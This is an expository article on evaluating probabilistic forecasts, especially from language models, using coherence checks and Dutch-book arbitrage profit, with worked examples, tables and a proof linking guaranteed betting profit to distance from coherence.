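# Coherence and arbitrage checks as evidence of calibration without ground truth

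## What is a coherence check, and when is it needed?

A coherence check tests whether a forecaster's probabilities for related questions are consistent with each other. If exactly one of two parties must win an election and a forecaster gives each a 60 percent chance, the probabilities add up to 120 percent instead of 100. At least one of them must be too high, and we can tell this before the election. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this example, with the Democrats and Republicans in the 2024 US presidential race, to introduce a set of such checks for language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

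People usually judge a forecaster by waiting for the outcomes and comparing them with the forecasts. A coherence check needs only the stated probabilities and the logical link between the questions, so it can run on the day of the forecast. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to a harder case, a model that reasons better than the people judging it. They reasoned that people can detect a mistake without knowing the correct decision if the model's decisions break a rule that people understand. They found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast that sports records would go up and down over the years, although a record can only improve.

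### The terms

A forecast is a probability for a question, such as 70 percent for "Will it rain in Boston tomorrow?" The forecaster can be a person, a model or a system built from several models. A question resolves when its true answer becomes known, which for the Boston question is at the end of tomorrow, but some questions never resolve.

Accuracy is how close forecasts are to the outcomes. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question. Some papers use "accuracy" for the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 percent. This measure is cruder, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025),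 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept it only as a sanity check.

A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the claims they give probability p, a share p turn out true. For example, it rains on seven of the ten days for which they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain. Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated.

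Informativeness is the average distance of forecasts from 50 percent, whether or not the forecasts lean in the right direction. Forecasts of 90 and 20 percent are 40 and 30 points away, so their informativeness is 35 points.

Coherence means that all the stated probabilities could come from one probability distribution. A 30 percent chance of rain and a 70 percent chance of no rain are coherent. Adding a 20 percent chance of "rain or snow" makes the set incoherent, because rain alone already has a 30 percent chance. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, build on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that probabilities are coherent exactly when no one can bet against them with a guaranteed profit. They also stress that coherence is a property of a model's answers, which may or may not match any beliefs it might have.

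A forecaster can easily have one of these properties without another. Suppose parties A and B compete in ten elections, and A wins eight of them, four of the first five and four of the last five. Five forecasters each give every party's probability of winning in every election, so each forecaster makes twenty forecasts.

| Forecaster | Chance given to A and to B | Coherent | Calibrated | Brier score | Average distance from 50% |
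|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80% and 20% | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 30 points |
| Undecided | 50% and 50% | Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0 points |
| Contrary | 20% and 80% | Yes | No | 0.52 | 30 points |
| Patchwork | 60% and 60% in the first five elections, 60% and 20% in the last five | No | Yes | 0.22 | 15 points |
| Generous | 90% and 20% | No | No | 0.165 | 35 points |

Contrary is coherent in every election but has by far the worst score. Patchwork is perfectly calibrated, even though none of its ten pairs of forecasts adds up to 100 percent. Nine of its fifteen forecasts of 60 percent come true, and so does one of its five forecasts of 20 percent. Generous is neither coherent nor calibrated, but it is still more accurate than Undecided, which is both.

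Coherence and good calibration together are weak evidence that a forecaster is useful. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, because one claim in a hundred comes true. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5 percent to each of the rest. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the 10 percent claims comes true and none of the 0.5 percent claims do. But the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to about 0.0085, and the second forecast is more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be.

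### Questions without usable answers

Forecasts can be scored when questions resolve soon, and AI systems now score well on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots in the summer of 2026, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the margin far too small to be significant. It is still unclear what these results imply for other kinds of questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the field's task now is to learn how this success decays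 on questions unlike the traditional ones.

Coherence checks are most clearly needed for forecasts of events decades away. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and could learn little from it. A proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results, and old forecasts are often too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but the date when that came true shifts by decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, the researchers found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people 15 and over. Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so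 their calibration can't be measured. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, did have probabilities to analyse, from judgments made in 1988 and 1997, some of them reaching 25 years ahead.

When a question is about a hidden cause, the answer already exists but nobody observes it. For example, a verbal autopsy estimates the cause of a death from a questionnaire, and *Calibration of answer probabilities in verbal autopsies by internal consistency* (2025) deals with how to judge these estimates when the records have no confirmed cause. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gives language models small puzzles of this kind, such as which of three faults explains an inspection log, or whether a news source is careful, given its past reports. Potash constructed the puzzles and can therefore compute the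 right probability for each, but an engineer with a real log often can't.

Some plans for safer AI depend on asking an AI about causes that people cannot observe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would assign probabilities to statements about the world, including hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. Training such a system is difficult because developers cannot give direct feedback on answers about things hidden from them, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains. For instance, they can see a drone's camera and laser-sensor feeds, but not the true size and shape of the objects that produced those readings.

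We can never observe the results of actions that weren't taken. If a woman went to college, we can record her income at 40. It is reasonable to wonder what she would have earned without college, but no record will ever contain the answer. Forecasting questions about the effect of a choice have the same problem. Alexander gives the example of how a Democratic win at the next election would change the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, the question of what happens after their win never resolves (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues give such questions a third outcome, "None"). If they win, we can't compare the result with what would have happened if they had lost.

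Another case is new kinds of question, which may resolve in time but have no track record when someone needs the forecast. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues mention pandemics before 2020. A forecaster's scores on elections and football were some evidence of general skill at that point, but no one knew how much of that skill would carry over to pandemics.

### Why backtesting does not replace the answers

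A backtest provides outcomes more quickly by using events that have already resolved. The evaluator asks a forecaster to answer as of a date before the events resolved, then scores the answers immediately. However, a language model learns from text that runs up to its training cutoff, and that text may include the outcome the model is supposed to forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites earlier work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who found that models often reproduce past values of economic and financial variables essentially word for word. Neither masking details in the prompt nor instructing the models to respect the historical date stopped this.

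In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can disregard what they know when told to. They told nine models to use only information available before January 2023, then asked them roughly 470 questions that resolved later. Some of the questions resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally on both groups, but it closed only 48 percent of the gap.

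The later questions may have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, had a Brier score of 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran to about the end of the year, had 0.136. On questions beyond both cutoffs, DeepSeek was no better than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so greater skill probably doesn't explain the difference. The comparison covers only two models, but its result is consistent with the rest of the study.

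Even a faint memory of an outcome can distort a model's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats memory as a pull on the forecast toward the truth. Suppose a forecast made without that memory would have been 60 percent and the event happened, giving a Brier score of 0.16. A faint memory that pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80 percent, lowers the score to 0.04. This is three quarters of the improvement that perfect recall would bring, because the Brier score is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

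Evaluators commonly look for contamination by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison misleads, because models legitimately know more about the months close to their cutoff. That knowledge then goes stale, so scores can worsen over time even without memorised answers. Four of the five leading models they tested showed this decline on questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs. They also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to distinguish memorised answers from legitimate knowledge, however many questions the backtest contains. They argue that backtests remain usable with one outside reference, either a known cutoff date, at which a sudden jump in error would reveal memorisation, or a comparison model whose training data certainly exclude the outcomes.

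Answers can also leak in other ways. Many forecasting systems search the web, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that search engines' date limits let later information through. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, though the date gained that association only in 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. A model can deduce this from the fact that it is being backtested in 2025, without any forecasting.

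Coherence checks avoid part of this problem. Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for probabilities about stock returns, and several of the models had training cutoffs after the period in question. Memory may therefore have improved those models' Brier scores, but the measure of incoherence is still meaningful because it doesn't use outcomes. Memory can also make a model look more coherent, though, because a model that had memorised every return would give perfectly coherent probabilities of 0 and 1.

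For hidden causes and untaken actions, a backtest has nothing to score, so anyone who relies on coherence checks there needs to know what failing or passing them shows. The forecaster who gives each party a 60 percent chance has made an error, but the total of 120 percent does not reveal which party's chance is too high, or how the same forecaster would do across many elections. Passing is also limited evidence, because a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes several of the checks that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use. Andrews (2026) adds in *Revealed Rationality* that a model which satisfies every requirement of this sort acts on some well-defined set of beliefs, but those beliefs could still be terrible. A harder question is whether a model that is coherent and systematically wrong would pass every possible check of this kind, and what further evidence would expose it.

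## Which relations between forecasts can be tested?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues test ten logical links between questions, and the table lists them with their formulas. F(P) is the probability a forecaster gives to event P. Unless a row gives another example, P is rain in Boston tomorrow, Q is rain in New York and R is rain in Providence. The last column shows how a forecaster would do by answering 50 percent to every question.

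| Check | Requirement | Example | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same | 0.7 = 0.7 | Passes |
| Implication ("Consequence") | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | Over an inch of rain, 0.2; any rain, 0.7 | Passes |
| And | F(P and Q) is at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q) | 0.3 ≤ 0.56 ≤ 0.6 | Passes |
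| Or | F(P or Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most F(P) + F(Q) and at most 1 | 0.7 ≤ 0.74 ≤ 1 | Passes |
| And with or ("AndOr") | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P and Q) + F(P or Q) | 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.56 + 0.74 | Passes |
| Or in two parts ("But") | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | 0.74 = 0.7 + 0.04 | Fails: 0.5 against 1 |
| Product rule ("Cond") | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Fails: 0.25 against 0.5 |
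| Longer product ("CondCond") | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504 | Fails: 0.125 against 0.5 |
| Total probability ("ExpEvidence") | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | School closure, with Q as snow: 0.38 = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 | Passes |

The lazy forecaster passes seven of the ten checks. A forecaster who gives every question a probability of zero passes nine and fails only the negation check. Real forecasters rarely satisfy an equation exactly, so Paleka and colleagues count a deviation as a failure only if it exceeds a set threshold.

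### Negation, paraphrase and implication

Negation is the simplest check. It tests only whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100 percent, so the forecaster who gave both parties 60 percent fails. A forecaster who has everything backwards still passes, like Contrary, who gave 20 percent to the stronger party and 80 percent to the weaker one.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) also tests partitions, which are sets of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen. For example, Boston could get no rain tomorrow, up to an inch, or more than an inch, so the three probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The lazy forecaster, whose probabilities add up to 150 percent, fails this test, but a forecaster who knows nothing and splits the total evenly passes.

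Paraphrase checks ask the same question twice in different words and test whether the forecasts match. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) calls this consistency "extensionality" and treats it as a precondition for coherence. If a model assigns probabilities to descriptions instead of events, the rules of probability can't be applied to them. A forecaster can pass these checks by giving the same answer to every question, or by looking only at the topic and giving 40 percent to every question about Boston's weather.

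An implication check uses two events where the first can't happen without the second. For example, if J.D. Vance wins the 2028 US presidential election, a Republican wins it, so Vance's chance of winning can't be higher than the party's. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote but a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent, so at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong.

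Random answers satisfy a single implication half the time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses a chain of six events, each contained in the next, which random answers put in the right order only once in 720 attempts. However, a forecaster who gives every event the same probability passes a chain of any length. A forecaster who gives 98 percent to a win by at least five points and 99 percent to a win by at least one point also passes, even if the race is actually close.

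### "And" and "or"

The forecasts for two events limit the forecast for both of them happening. If the chance of rain is 70 percent in Boston and 60 percent in New York, the chance of rain in both cities must be between 30 and 60 percent. It can't be more than 60 percent because rain in both cities can't be more likely than rain in New York. It can't be less than 30 percent because Boston has a 30 percent chance of staying dry and New York has a 40 percent chance, so the chance that at least one stays dry is at most 70 percent.

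By similar reasoning, the chance of rain in at least one city must lie between 70 and 100 percent. These ranges are wide, so many wrong forecasts fit inside them. They narrow when both events are nearly certain or nearly impossible. If two events have chances of 95 and 90 percent, the chance that both happen must lie between 85 and 90 percent.

A stricter check combines "and" with "or". Adding the chances of rain in the two cities counts the days with rain in both twice, so the sum must equal the chance of rain in at least one city plus the chance of rain in both. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent to "both" and 90 percent to "at least one". Each forecast is within its range, but they add up to 140 percent, while the forecasts for the two cities add up to 130 percent. A forecaster who gives the same answer to every question still passes, because each side of the equation has two forecasts.

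The check that Paleka and colleagues call "But" catches a lazy forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question. It splits "rain in Boston or New York" into "rain in Boston" and "rain in New York but not Boston." These can't both happen, so their chances must add up to the chance of rain in at least one city. The lazy forecaster's answers for the two parts add up to 100 percent, but it gives only 50 percent to rain in at least one city.

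### The two rules for conditional forecasts

The product rule links a conditional forecast to two ordinary ones. If Boston has a 70 percent chance of rain, and New York has an 80 percent chance given that it rains in Boston, then the chance of rain in both cities is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent. The lazy forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question fails this test, because the rule requires 25 percent for "both". But a forecaster who changes only that answer to 25 percent passes without knowing anything about the weather.

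By the law of total probability, a forecast must equal the average of two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of snow tonight, and a school has an 80 percent chance of closing tomorrow if it snows and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. In 100 such nights, we would expect 24 closures after the 30 nights with snow and 14 after the 70 without. The chance of a closure must therefore be 38 percent. A forecaster who gives the same probability for every question also passes this check, because any weighted average of 50 percent and 50 percent, for example, is 50 percent.

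Another poor forecaster passes all seven checks that combine separate events by treating all events as unrelated and multiplying their probabilities. If it gives Boston a 70 percent chance of rain and New York 60 percent, it gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent for rain in both cities, 88 percent for rain in at least one, and 60 percent for rain in New York whether or not it rains in Boston. These forecasts are perfectly consistent with each other, but the forecaster ignores that one storm often reaches both cities. Whether we can learn much from such checks therefore depends on which events we choose.

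### How to make linked questions in bulk

Paleka and colleagues began with three groups of base questions. They took over 500 from Metaculus and a similar platform, Manifold, and kept the 242 that passed a quality filter. The filter, a language model, removed questions with vague criteria or with a title that disagreed with the detailed rules. For the second group, language models wrote 2,621 questions from news articles. Questions taken from the news mostly resolve "yes", so a model also varied them, for instance by turning a question about Tesla's software upgrades in China into one about Ford's in the United States. The third group had 900 questions about events up to 2028.

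Models that write questions can have outdated information. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer system that searches the web before it proposes questions. Without this step, models produced questions such as whether a space mission would take place by the end of 2025, when it had already moved to 2026.

The next step is to turn base questions into linked sets. A negation needs one base question, while "and", "or" and conditional checks need two or more. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the combined questions and told it to keep every detail of the original rules, because the forecaster would see only the combined version. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose, so the wording suggested in the instructions was "Will either of the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?" The deadline came from a simple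 calculation, such as taking the later of the two original dates.

Pairing questions at random produces combinations that nobody would ask about. One of their examples is whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40 percent by 2040. To avoid these, they had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance from 0 to 10 and kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. The quality of the selected questions still looks uneven. One published set asks whether the global space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, first given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026 and then given that they don't. A forecaster who ignores the condition is probably almost right, so this set mostly tests arithmetic.

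Finally, another model call checks that the link holds. The prompt for implications tells the model to reject a plausible but invalid pair, in which at least half of the world's population living in Asia in 2050 is taken to imply that Asia has at least 3 billion people. That inference assumes that the world has at least 6 billion people by then. In a valid pair, one question defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people and the other as more than 10.

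Yuan and colleagues report that such a judge rejected only 1 of 1,581 negations and 25 of 1,587 chains of implications, but 35 of 404 partitions, probably because it is harder to write several outcomes without gaps or overlaps. They then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no errors. This is reassuring, but a sample of 50 can't rule out a low error rate. If 5.8 percent of the approved sets were faulty, a sample of 50 would still contain no faulty ones about 5 percent of the time.

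An evaluator can also look for linked questions that already exist. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, searched over 100,000 events on ten prediction markets for questions that were equivalent or implied one another. Checking every pair would have taken on the order of ten billion comparisons, so they picked the 20 most similar descriptions for each event and had language models compare the detailed rules. About 6 percent of the events were linked to an event on another platform.

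Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem of verification by constructing events whose relations are certain. They divide a stock's possible return on a given day into four ranges, measured in standard deviations, such as "below −1" and "−1 to 0". Combining these ranges in every possible way gives 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The definitions determine which events are unions or complements of others. However, the results concern only stock returns, while generated questions can cover politics, science or any other subject.

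### How a faulty link creates a false violation

If two questions aren't related in the way a check assumes, a forecaster can fail the check by being right about both. Gebele and Matthes found an example in two markets on the highest temperature in New York. One platform used the weather station in Central Park and the other used LaGuardia Airport's, which often records a different temperature. Both their system and a human annotator wrongly treated the questions as equivalent. Suppose a careful forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of a hot day at one station and 46 percent at the other. A paraphrase check would count the difference as an error, while a forecaster who never reads the rules would give the same answer to both questions and pass.

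Dates can cause the same trouble. In one of Paleka and colleagues' example questions, the title is about SpaceX landing people on Mars before 2030, but the detailed rules count any landing up to the end of 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title alone, a landing in June 2030 would make both the question and its supposed negation true. A forecaster could then give 8 percent to a landing by the end of 2030 and 95 percent to no landing before 2030, which add up to 103 percent, without making any mistake.

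A question and its supposed negation can also both resolve as "no". "Will the Democrat win?" and "Will the Republican win?" are not exact opposites if an independent could win, so forecasts of 48 and 49 percent are coherent and leave 3 percent for everyone else. Resolution rules can cause the same problem. Another published example, about a Russian Moon mission, resolves as "no" if clear information is missing. If the negation kept that clause, both questions would resolve as "no" whenever the facts were unclear.

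The direction of the deviation helps tell a real violation from a false one. When the questions leave a gap, a total below 100 percent may be correct, but a total above it is still an error because the two events can't both happen. When the questions overlap, as in the Mars example, a total above 100 percent may be correct and a total below it is an error.

Faulty links matter more when the forecaster fails fewer checks. If 2 percent of the links are faulty, they explain very little when a forecaster fails half of the checks, but they could explain most of the failures when it fails only 3 percent. Evaluators who test a highly coherent model should therefore read the failed sets by hand before attributing the failures to the model.

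### Three meanings of "if"

Conditional questions are the hardest to word, because readers can interpret "if" in three ways, each giving a different number. In the school example, the chance of snow tonight is 30 percent and the chance that the school closes tomorrow is 38 percent. A conditional question would be "What is the chance of snow if the school closes?"

- The conditional probability looks only at the cases where the school closes. Of the 38 closures in 100 such nights, 24 follow snow, so the answer is 24/38, or 63 percent.
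- In classical logic, "if the school closes, then it snows" is a material conditional. It is false only when the school closes without snow, which has a 14 percent chance, so its probability is 86 percent.
- The effect of bringing the condition about is a question of cause. If the head teacher decided today to close the school whatever the weather, the chance of snow would stay at 30 percent.

Only the first number, the conditional probability, belongs in the product rule. Multiplying it by the chance of a closure gives the correct 24 percent for snow and a closure together. A forecaster who read the question the second way would seem to imply 33 percent, and one who read it the third way 11 percent. Both would fail the check because of the question's wording, even if all their forecasts were right.

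Few people use the material conditional in ordinary speech. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it becomes more probable as its condition becomes less likely. If the school closed half as often in both kinds of weather, the conditional probability would still be 63 percent, but the probability of the material conditional would rise from 86 to 93 percent. Almost all philosophers and linguists reject it as an account of "if", but some tests of language models have treated it as correct reasoning.

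An "if" sentence can also suggest that the two events are connected. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) separates this suggestion from the probability by asking models about 144 conditional statements in different forms. In one form, the model supposes that Mark is wearing socks and then judges how likely it is that his TV will work. In another, it judges the probability of the whole sentence "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working." The TV probably works whatever Mark is wearing, but the sentence sounds odd because it hints at a connection, so the first form is safer for a product-rule check.

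Paleka and colleagues use phrases such as "given" and "conditional on", which fit the conditional probability. But they describe their questions about the House majority and the space industry as evaluating "the influence of one event on another", which is closer to the causal reading. Andrews and Sarkar are clearer in their questions about stock returns up to ten years ahead. They tell the model to treat every probability as conditional on the stock's survival, meaning that it is still listed with a valid return on the day being forecast, and to give no probability to the stock disappearing.

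A forecaster could pass all ten checks and still be wrong about what an election would cause, because the checks cover only ordinary and conditional probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election and 10 percent if they lose. A weak economy might make both a Democratic win and a crash more likely, so the win itself need not add any risk. The difference between conditional probability and causation matters most to someone who wants to use a forecast to make a decision.

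## How does a guaranteed betting profit measure incoherence?

A failed check shows that some forecasts don't fit together, but not how badly. Forecasts of 60 percent for each of the two parties in an election break the negation rule, and so do forecasts of 50 and 51 percent, though few people would worry about those. We can measure how serious the fault is by treating each forecast as a price and working out how much a bettor would be sure to win.

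Suppose a forecaster gives each party 60 percent and will trade at those prices. A ticket that pays $1 if party A wins costs 60 cents, and so does a ticket on party B. A bettor sells the forecaster one of each and collects $1.20. Exactly one party wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents. A set of bets that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If both forecasts were 40 percent, the bettor would instead buy the two tickets for 80 cents and collect $1.

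### De Finetti's theorem

A forecaster's probabilities for a finite list of events are coherent if they extend to a probability measure. De Finetti's theorem, as Andrews states it, is that they are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them.

No combination of bets can guarantee a profit against coherent forecasts. If the forecasts come from one probability distribution, then under that distribution each ticket's price equals its average payout. Every bet and every combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, and a profit that averages zero can't be positive in every outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this half of the result in 1955.

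The other half is that a Dutch book exists against every incoherent list of forecasts. For a simple violation, we can write down the bets directly, as with the two parties. In a long list, the incoherence may come from many forecasts together, so we need a general proof, which comes from calculating the largest profit a bettor can guarantee.

### The linear program

Andrews and Sarkar start from the most detailed outcomes that the events can distinguish, which they call atoms. The two events "rain in Boston" and "rain in New York" give four atoms: rain in both cities, only in Boston, only in New York, and in neither. For event i and atom j, let M_ij be 1 if the event happens in that atom and 0 if it doesn't. Let p_i be the forecast for event i.

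The bettor chooses a stake b_i for each event. Its size is the amount the ticket pays, and its sign is positive for buying and negative for selling. If atom j occurs, the bettor makes b_i × (M_ij − p_i) on event i. For example, a bettor who sells a $1 ticket at 60 cents has a stake of −1, losing 40 cents if the event happens and making 60 cents if it doesn't.

Adding up these amounts gives the bettor's total profit in each atom. The bettor wants the smallest of the totals to be as large as possible. Without a limit on stakes this has no useful answer, because doubling every stake doubles the profit. For this reason *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total stake to 1, counting purchases and sales alike, and get a number they call the arbitrage profit:

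arbitrage profit = max over stakes with Σ|b_i| ≤ 1 of [ min over atoms j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ]

Finding the largest guaranteed profit is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it exactly. The program has one extra unknown, t, for the guaranteed profit, and makes t as large as possible while keeping the total in every atom at least t.

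### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Suppose we make the forecasts coherent while keeping the largest change to any one of them as small as possible. That largest change equals the arbitrage profit. De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, had already shown that inconsistency measures based on distance coincide with those based on Dutch books. Andrews and Sarkar prove the version used here, and Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a similar short proof.

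Let π be a probability distribution over the atoms, and let q_i be the probability that π gives to event i. The coherent set contains every list q that some choice of π produces.

1. Fix the stakes. The bettor's profit in the worst atom equals the lowest average profit under any distribution π, because an average can't fall below its smallest part and π can put all its weight on the worst atom. The average profit under π is Σ b_i (q_i − p_i). The arbitrage profit is therefore what the bettor gets by choosing stakes first, when an opponent then picks the worst π.
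2. Reverse the order, so that the opponent picks π before the bettor picks stakes. The minimax theorem guarantees the same result, because the average profit is linear in the stakes and in π, and both come from closed, bounded sets without dents or holes.
3. Fix π. The bettor can now see the gap q_i − p_i for every event. The best use of a total stake of 1 is to put all of it on the event with the largest gap, buying if the gap is positive and selling if it is negative. The profit is then the size of that gap, so the opponent picks the π that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

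The result is:

arbitrage profit = min over coherent lists q of [ max over events i of |q_i − p_i| ]

This also completes the proof of de Finetti's theorem. If the arbitrage profit is zero, some coherent list matches the forecasts exactly, so the forecasts are coherent. An incoherent list therefore allows a positive profit.

The two formulas make an answer easy to check by hand. Any set of bets gives a lower bound on the largest guaranteed profit, and any coherent list gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, that number is the exact value.

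For the forecasts of 60 and 60 percent, the bettor sells a 50-cent ticket on each party, for a total stake of $1. The bettor collects 30 cents per ticket and pays out 50 cents on one of them, making a profit of 10 cents. Changing both forecasts to 50 percent makes them coherent and moves each by 10 points. The arbitrage profit is therefore exactly 0.1.

In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a model forecast a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a bet that pays a third of a unit on each narrow range, for about 0.2611 in total, and sells a bet that pays the same amount on the wide range for about 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third of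 a unit and pays out a third of a unit. Otherwise, no bet pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.0111.

We can repair these three forecasts by raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.0111, which gives 0.4111 + 0.3944 = 0.8056 after rounding. The model also answered eleven other questions about the same return, but they don't raise the profit.

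In both examples, the profit is the gap in the equation divided by the number of forecasts in it: 0.2 divided by two for the election, and 0.0334 divided by three for the stock. The same gap therefore yields a smaller profit when the correction can be spread over more forecasts. In the earlier rain example, the forecasts for the two cities added up to 130 percent, while the forecasts for "both" and "at least one" added up to 140 percent. That 10-point gap involves four forecasts, so the profit is 0.025.

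The distance also shows how much incoherence rounding can create. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding moves a forecast by at most 0.00005. If the unrounded forecasts were coherent, the arbitrage profit of the rounded ones can't exceed 0.00005.

Conditional forecasts also allow Dutch books, but the guaranteed profit need not equal the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts. A bet on rain in New York given rain in Boston is usually called off, with stakes returned, if Boston stays dry. If a forecaster gives 50 percent to rain in Boston, to rain in New York given rain in Boston, and to rain in both, a bettor can buy 0.2 units of the Boston ticket and 0.4 units of the conditional ticket, and sell 0.4 units of the "both" ticket. This makes 0.1 whatever the weather, and no other bets with a total stake of 1 guarantee more. But the smallest change that makes the forecasts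 coherent moves each of them by about 0.118, to 61.8, 61.8 and 38.2 percent. The proof that profit equals distance fails here because the product rule multiplies two forecasts, which makes the set of coherent forecasts curved.

### A bookmaker who changes the prices

Paleka and colleagues keep the profit finite in another way, by letting the price move as the bettor trades so that each further trade is less attractive. Their bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, an automatic bookmaker based on a design that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2002. A bettor who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm.

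Suppose a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its negation. The bettor moves the two prices to r and 1 − r, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is then:

- 2 log r − log a − log(1 − b) if the event happens
- 2 log(1 − r) − log(1 − a) − log b if it doesn't

Raising r increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it if the event doesn't. The guaranteed profit, which is the smaller of the two, is therefore largest where they are equal. Solving for r and substituting it back gives:

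guaranteed profit = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) )

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 total 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 total 0.9. Both totals miss 1 by ten percentage points, and the linear program gives a profit of 0.05 for each pair. The logarithmic market gives different profits. For 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are about 0.4472 and 0.5477, which add up to 0.9949 and give a profit of about 0.010. For 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are about 0.9387 and 0.0332, and the profit is about 0.057, more than five times the profit for the first pair.

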